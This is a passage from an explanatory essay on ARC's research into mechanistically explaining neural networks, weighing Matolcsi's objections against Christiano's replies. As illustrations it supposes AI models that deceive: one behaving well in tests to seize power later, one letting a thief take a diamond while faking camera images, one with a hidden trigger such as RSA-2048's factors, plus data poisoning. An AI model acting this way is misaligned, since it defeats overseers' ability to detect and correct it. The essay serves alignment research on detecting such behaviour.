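Random recurrent networks pose the same challenge and are closer to real neural networks. They reuse the same weights at every step, so small chance effects can build up. For example, if a simplified recurrent network without activation functions amplifies one pattern of activity 10% more than any other at each step, then after 50 steps that pattern has gained on the others by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117. In a multilayer perceptron, the new weights at each layer would favour different patterns, so the advantage would not build up in the same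 way. An estimator for random recurrent networks would have to find such patterns, and far more complicated ones, without advice. ARC hopes that a method for this case would also provide the estimator for incompressible programs that its compression plan needs.

Even so, random programs are a much easier test than the programs a capable model would write. A random program has structure only by luck, whereas a model might try thousands of programs and keep one that works. That program could reflect far more selection than G could make up for by blind search, so G would have to follow the model's reasoning, much as E follows training.

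The main problem with structure produced at run time is how long explanations must be and how much time it takes to find them. Once a particular program has run, the no-coincidence principle gives as much reason as before to expect an explanation of anything surprising it did. But an explanation of limited length, written before the program is known, cannot describe the structure of every program the network might run, so G would have to find the missing part within its time limit.

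### AI systems that build other AI systems

A model might also train or design another AI system. Matolcsi considered an AI that has to protect a diamond in a vault and can delegate the work to a new AI or to people it hires. Any short explanation of why the cameras keep showing the diamond would probably rely on the goals and competence of whoever does the work. People also explain everyday events this way. They expect food on a shop's shelves because the employees are competent and stocking the shelves is their job.

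Matolcsi worries that such explanations miss the important difference between an AI that guards a diamond and one that lets a thief take it and feeds the cameras a false image. "A competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" fits both equally well. He didn't know how much of an explanation could safely take this form, or how ARC planned to limit it.

Christiano agreed in 2026 that the problem is real. He wrote that an AI that builds another AI will itself be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, meaning whether it will do what its makers intend. An aligned AI may fail to align its successors, just as it may fail at any other difficult task. ARC can offer better techniques to AIs that do research, as it does to human researchers, but it doesn't promise that all future systems will be aligned.

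This considerably limits what an estimate for the first system can show. ARC's methods might show that the first AI is unlikely to build a dangerous successor on purpose, but there could still be a substantial chance that it builds one by mistake. To estimate that chance, G would have to predict the result of a training run that has not yet happened. If that run counted as part of the first AI's running time, the MSP would allow G at least as long as the run takes, but a single estimate could then take as much compute as training a frontier model.

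The easier option is to wait until the second AI exists and explain it separately. If the explanation is as hard to recover from finished weights as cryptography suggests, an explainer would have to run alongside the second AI's training from the start. The first AI would have to set this up, or at least keep the code, data and random seed so that someone else could repeat the run.

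## Structure that comes from the training data

Whether a random circuit has property P depends only on its gates, so the reason for P must be somewhere in the circuit. A trained network's low loss is a match between the network and a set of data, and part of the reason for it lies in the world that produced the data. The no-coincidence principle still implies that such a close match has a reason, but an explainer that looks only at the network and its training can't find all of it.

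David Matolcsi gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which follows "Barack" with "Obama". Some of its weights link the two words, which explains the output but not why it is usually correct. It is usually correct because a man named Barack Obama became president, which had political and economic causes, and so on back to the Big Bang. No explanation of GPT-2 can include all this, so it has to include the link as an unexplained empirical regularity, meaning a fact the network learned from data and whose cause lies outside the network.

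Surprise accounting can roughly measure how much such a fact explains. Suppose that "Barack" occurs 1,000 times in the data, always followed by "Obama", and that the network chooses each next word from 50,000. If it guessed at random, the probability of getting all 1,000 right would be about 2^(−15,600), which amounts to 15,600 bits of surprise. Stating that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes about 31 bits, so this fact removes nearly all the surprise, but those 31 bits remain whatever anyone discovers about the weights.

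*You Are What You Eat* argues that patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. If so, an explainer has to study the data as well as the computation.

ARC's work on small networks avoids the problem, because a task such as finding the second largest number has an exact definition and needs no facts about the world. According to Matolcsi, this was a large part of why ARC chose such tasks. The problem remains for real applications. One ARC researcher at first suggested that a framework for explaining networks could be useful without solving it, but conceded after further discussion that any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data.

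### How much to take as given

Matolcsi came to suspect that empirical regularities were the central question of ARC's agenda and the point where it was most likely to fail. He noticed that ARC's researchers often postponed their hardest questions until they had solved this one. ARC recommends his 2025 posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

An explainer that takes too much as given is useless for safety. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. It might do so because it seeks power and behaving nicely in tests is a good way to get power later, or it might be a model that would behave nicely anyway. The explanation has to distinguish these cases, so it can't just describe the behavior as a regularity that the model learned from its training data.

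An explainer that takes too little as given may never finish. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. An explainer rewarded for such depth might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. This could take arbitrarily more compute than training the model, and the explainer might run out of time before it reached anything related to deception.

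Explaining only the model's own thinking, and not its knowledge of the world, doesn't solve this. The two may be impossible to separate. Some facts about the world also need explaining if the model knows the explanation. For example, a model that plans to act only when it sees a certain signal may have reasons to expect that signal, and those reasons affect how likely a catastrophe is. A model's thinking could also contain many oddities that the model can't explain, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology.

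Matolcsi concluded that the explainer would have to aim at whatever the AI itself understands. He doubted that this goal makes sense in general. It is hard to see what a tiny network that finds the second largest of a few numbers could be said to understand.

ARC also considered tracing the catastrophe detector's output back to the parts of the model that affect it, so that the explainer could ignore the rest. ARC had no method for this tracing when Matolcsi left. The explainer also has to start work during pre-training, when a language model is only learning to predict text. The obvious thing to explain at that stage is the model's low loss on the text, which depends on a vast number of empirical regularities.

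One commenter replied that gradient descent already makes the same kind of trade-off. A network doesn't have enough weights to memorise separately that each object falls, but it has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack" because it can't derive that. Training to lower the loss determines which facts the network stores and which it derives from something more general, so developers don't have to specify this. The hope is to find a similar loss for explanations, so that the explainer takes a fact as given only to the extent that the network does. The explainer would then have to explain a deceptive model's good behaviour, because the model derives that behaviour from its aims instead of storing it as a basic fact.

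Matolcsi objected that gradient descent can learn a good model of the world without avoiding scheming, whereas the explainer has to uncover scheming reliably, even where it doesn't affect the model's performance, and without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance. This is a serious objection to the analogy. A bad trade-off in a network raises its loss, so training can correct it, but an explainer that overlooks the reason for a model's good behaviour may still make equally accurate predictions on ordinary training data.

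### Explaining every computation

Paul Christiano gave a bolder answer in a 2026 comment, after he returned to ARC. He no longer wants to choose which parts of a computation to explain. In his view, a purely computational system should have a complete explanation, and explanations should need empirical regularities only for data from an unknown source.

In 2025, ARC was still willing to treat some logical facts as regularities, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This worried Christiano, because anyone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact could accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. Under the new view, the queen's value follows from the rules of chess and the networks playing. An estimator should be able to calculate how much losing the queen reduces a network's chance of beating a particular opponent (by 96.2%, say), and do so more accurately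 than by playing a set of games.

Together with the estimators of growing budget described earlier, this removes the choice that worried Matolcsi, at least for computation. It also makes ARC's claim easier to refute, because ARC can't blame empirical regularities if it fails to explain a chess network. But it makes the goal much more ambitious. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he expects the mechanistic part of explaining a chess network to be about as hard as it is for a language model.

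For models trained on real data, Christiano would first learn facts about the data, then explain the network's behaviour mechanistically, taking those facts as given. The most ambitious goals in *Returning to ARC* depend on this separation, among other conditions.

The same method would cover the tools that a model uses. Matolcsi had pointed out that a model's success may depend on a Python interpreter, a search engine or the people it talks to, and that an analysis of the weights can't include everything about these. ARC answered at the time that the explanation needs to contain only as much as the model knows. Matolcsi never understood how such an explanation could account for the model's actual success, rather than its beliefs about its success. Christiano's answer is that the explanation should include facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator gives accurate results.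 A flexible learned model would represent these facts, and training would reward it for predicting intermediate quantities as well as the final outcome.

Christiano relies on a preference for simple facts to stop "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" from becoming one of the learned facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a network, but a claim about how model M behaves is about as complicated as M itself, because stating it requires describing M. In the example above, the first fact takes 31 bits, whereas a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits. M could in principle receive only inputs on which it happens to behave nicely, but no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

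However, the training data may contain thousands of conversations in which an assistant behaves nicely when asked to, a simpler pattern that one can describe without mentioning M. Christiano's method seems able to handle this case, because the pattern describes only the data and doesn't explain how M's computation produces outputs that match them. A model that follows a simple rule of politeness and a model that is hiding its aims could match the same conversations, but they would need different mechanistic explanations.

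The case of apples and the Moon is also less of a problem. Learning the two facts separately takes slightly more bits than deriving them from gravity, but the explainer doesn't have to look for the derivation. If the network has learned the theory, the theory affects its computation, so the explainer has to include it. But the explanation may not include the fact that the theory is true. The estimator could then predict what the network would calculate about a new satellite, but not whether the satellite would really follow that path. This could matter a great deal if the network's plan depends on the satellite's actual path.

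Christiano admits that one must still choose which facts about the data to learn. He wants roughly the facts that the AI has learned. The AI learns by lowering its loss, so he thinks that learning everything needed to predict the loss would capture at least everything the AI could have learned about its environment.

This depends on how precisely one predicts the loss. Suppose a fact matters for one word in a million, and ignoring it changes the predicted loss on that word by 1. The average loss then changes by only a millionth, and detecting the difference by sampling would take about a trillion runs. An explainer that only had to match sampling's accuracy on the average loss could therefore miss facts that matter in rare situations, where a catastrophe is most likely to go unnoticed. Predicting intermediate quantities should help, because a fact with little effect on the average loss may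 have a large effect on some part of the network.

Some data also have no simpler description. If someone trains a network on pairs of x and f(x), where f is a random function, the explainer can only list the pairs. Christiano thinks models capable of being misaligned are different because they do a lot of internal work, such as planning and inference, so facts about the data should be a much smaller part of the explanation. ARC has not tested this. He thinks ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and that if ARC fails, it will probably have already failed in those settings.

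### Learning about the data from samples

Measuring facts about data seems to conflict with ARC's ban on extrapolating from samples. Michael Winer of ARC accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count. He argues that counting is acceptable here because nothing has optimised nature's parameters to look good to us, whereas gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to do so, and possibly to fool us. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone deliberately tampers with the training data.

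His simplest example has inputs that follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation but an unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network outputs 1 only when its input is above 3, which happens for about 0.135% of inputs. Counting the 1s in a sample is inefficient because nearly all the inputs are below 3. But every input helps to estimate the mean, so the mechanistic method is about as accurate as counting with 70 times as many inputs.

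This advantage depends on the assumption that the inputs follow a bell curve. If one input in a thousand comes from another source and is always above 3, the true rate is about 0.235%. A researcher who looked at 500 inputs would probably see none of these exceptions. The mechanistic calculation would then be wrong even if the researcher understood the network perfectly. Christiano acknowledges in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the learned hypotheses about the data have to generalise well. So ARC's plan still requires extrapolation, but only about the data.

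Samples of ordinary data also can't reveal every dangerous input. ARC gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number that may be too large for the developers to factor. A description learned from past conversations can capture normal use, but it would give such an input almost no probability. ARC therefore wants its search for dangerous inputs to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from.

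Another way to describe real inputs is to train a generative model that turns random bits into realistic examples. A question about the network's behaviour on those examples is then purely mathematical. Matolcsi objected that this only moves the problem to the generator, which learned from real data. An explainer might waste its time working out why the generator produces what it does. One commenter answered that if explaining a network takes little compute on top of training it, then explaining the generator as well should be feasible. Matolcsi agreed that the extra compute was not a separate objection, but maintained that some network in the chain still has to learn from real data.

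### Searches that took place before training

Winer's exception covers deliberate tampering, but the same reasoning seems to apply to any data that another AI model produced, because gradient descent also optimised that model's parameters to look good. Such data also create a problem for ARC's argument about how much computation search takes, and none of the replies above addresses this problem.

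Suppose a developer trains a large teacher network with 10^26 operations, then trains a smaller student to imitate the teacher's outputs with 10^24. The student may acquire abilities that took the teacher a hundred times as much computation to find as the student's training used. ARC argues that explaining something should take no more computation than finding it. But the teacher's training found these abilities, and under the train-and-explain statement, the explaining algorithm E gets only about as much time as the student's training.

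For example, suppose the teacher discovered through millions of games against itself that a strange chess opening move is very strong, and the student learned the move by copying the teacher. E can easily explain why the student plays the move. Explaining why the student wins more often as a result may require much of the analysis that the teacher's games provided. Christiano's rule doesn't allow E to treat the move's strength as a brute fact, because it follows from the rules of chess.

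The effect is clearest when luck is involved. In the earlier contest among random functions, E could identify the winner as a fluke because it had access to the training algorithm T's trials of the alternatives. If a teacher had run the contest beforehand and passed on only the winning label, the student's T would just copy the label, and E would detect nothing unusual. As with a program obfuscated before training, someone could write the missing information into E's code, but the train-and-explain statement provides no way to find that information.

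The teacher can be human writing instead of an AI. Books contain the results of centuries of work, and a network can learn the Rabin-Miller primality test from a few pages, though mathematicians took far longer to find it. On this view, nearly all training on human text relies on searches that someone else has already done.

An explainer could also watch the teacher's training. This is practical if the teacher's developer does it during training, and the result could be useful for many students. Doing it later is much less practical because, as with an old base model, someone would have to repeat the expensive original training. The teacher may also belong to another company, and some training data comes from processes that nobody can rerun, such as the history of mathematics. Even a complete explanation of the teacher's weights might not explain the student, which may do the same things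 in a different way.

A more promising reply is that the data may let E find the structure with little compute. If a teacher uses an enormous amount of computation to factor a number and the student memorises the factors, E only has to multiply them to show why the answer is right. A book that describes the Rabin-Miller test may also contain an explanation of why it works. More generally, each bit of useful information halves the number of candidates in an exhaustive search, so about 7 bits make up for a hundredfold difference in compute, and a teacher's outputs contain far more than 7 bits.

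But the data has to contain the right information. A list of winning moves might not reveal much about why they win, and you can't tell from a lucky function's label that it won a contest. In parity learning, even a large amount of data may give gradient descent almost no signal about a short answer.

The reply works best for explaining how the student operates. Apart from its initial weights, everything in the student was produced by its own training, using its own training compute, so ARC's original argument applies to its mechanisms as well as it does to any other network's. The main exception is a mechanism that the data contain only in disguised form, which would bring back the problem of obfuscation. The reply is much weaker at explaining why the student's answers are correct, because the student can copy an answer without copying the reason for it.

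ARC could let E take such answers as given, as it does with facts about the world, though this would partly reverse Christiano's decision to explain every logical fact. It would probably do little harm for a chess move, which takes only a few bits to state, but it would be riskier for facts about how other AI systems behave. Suppose the data include many transcripts of a teacher that behaved well in tests, and the student will later take instructions from that teacher. An estimator that learned "the teacher gives harmless instructions" from the transcripts would rely on the assumption ARC set out to avoid, that a trained network's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. To avoid this, the estimator would have to treat the teacher as another computation to explain, which again requires a record of the teacher's training.
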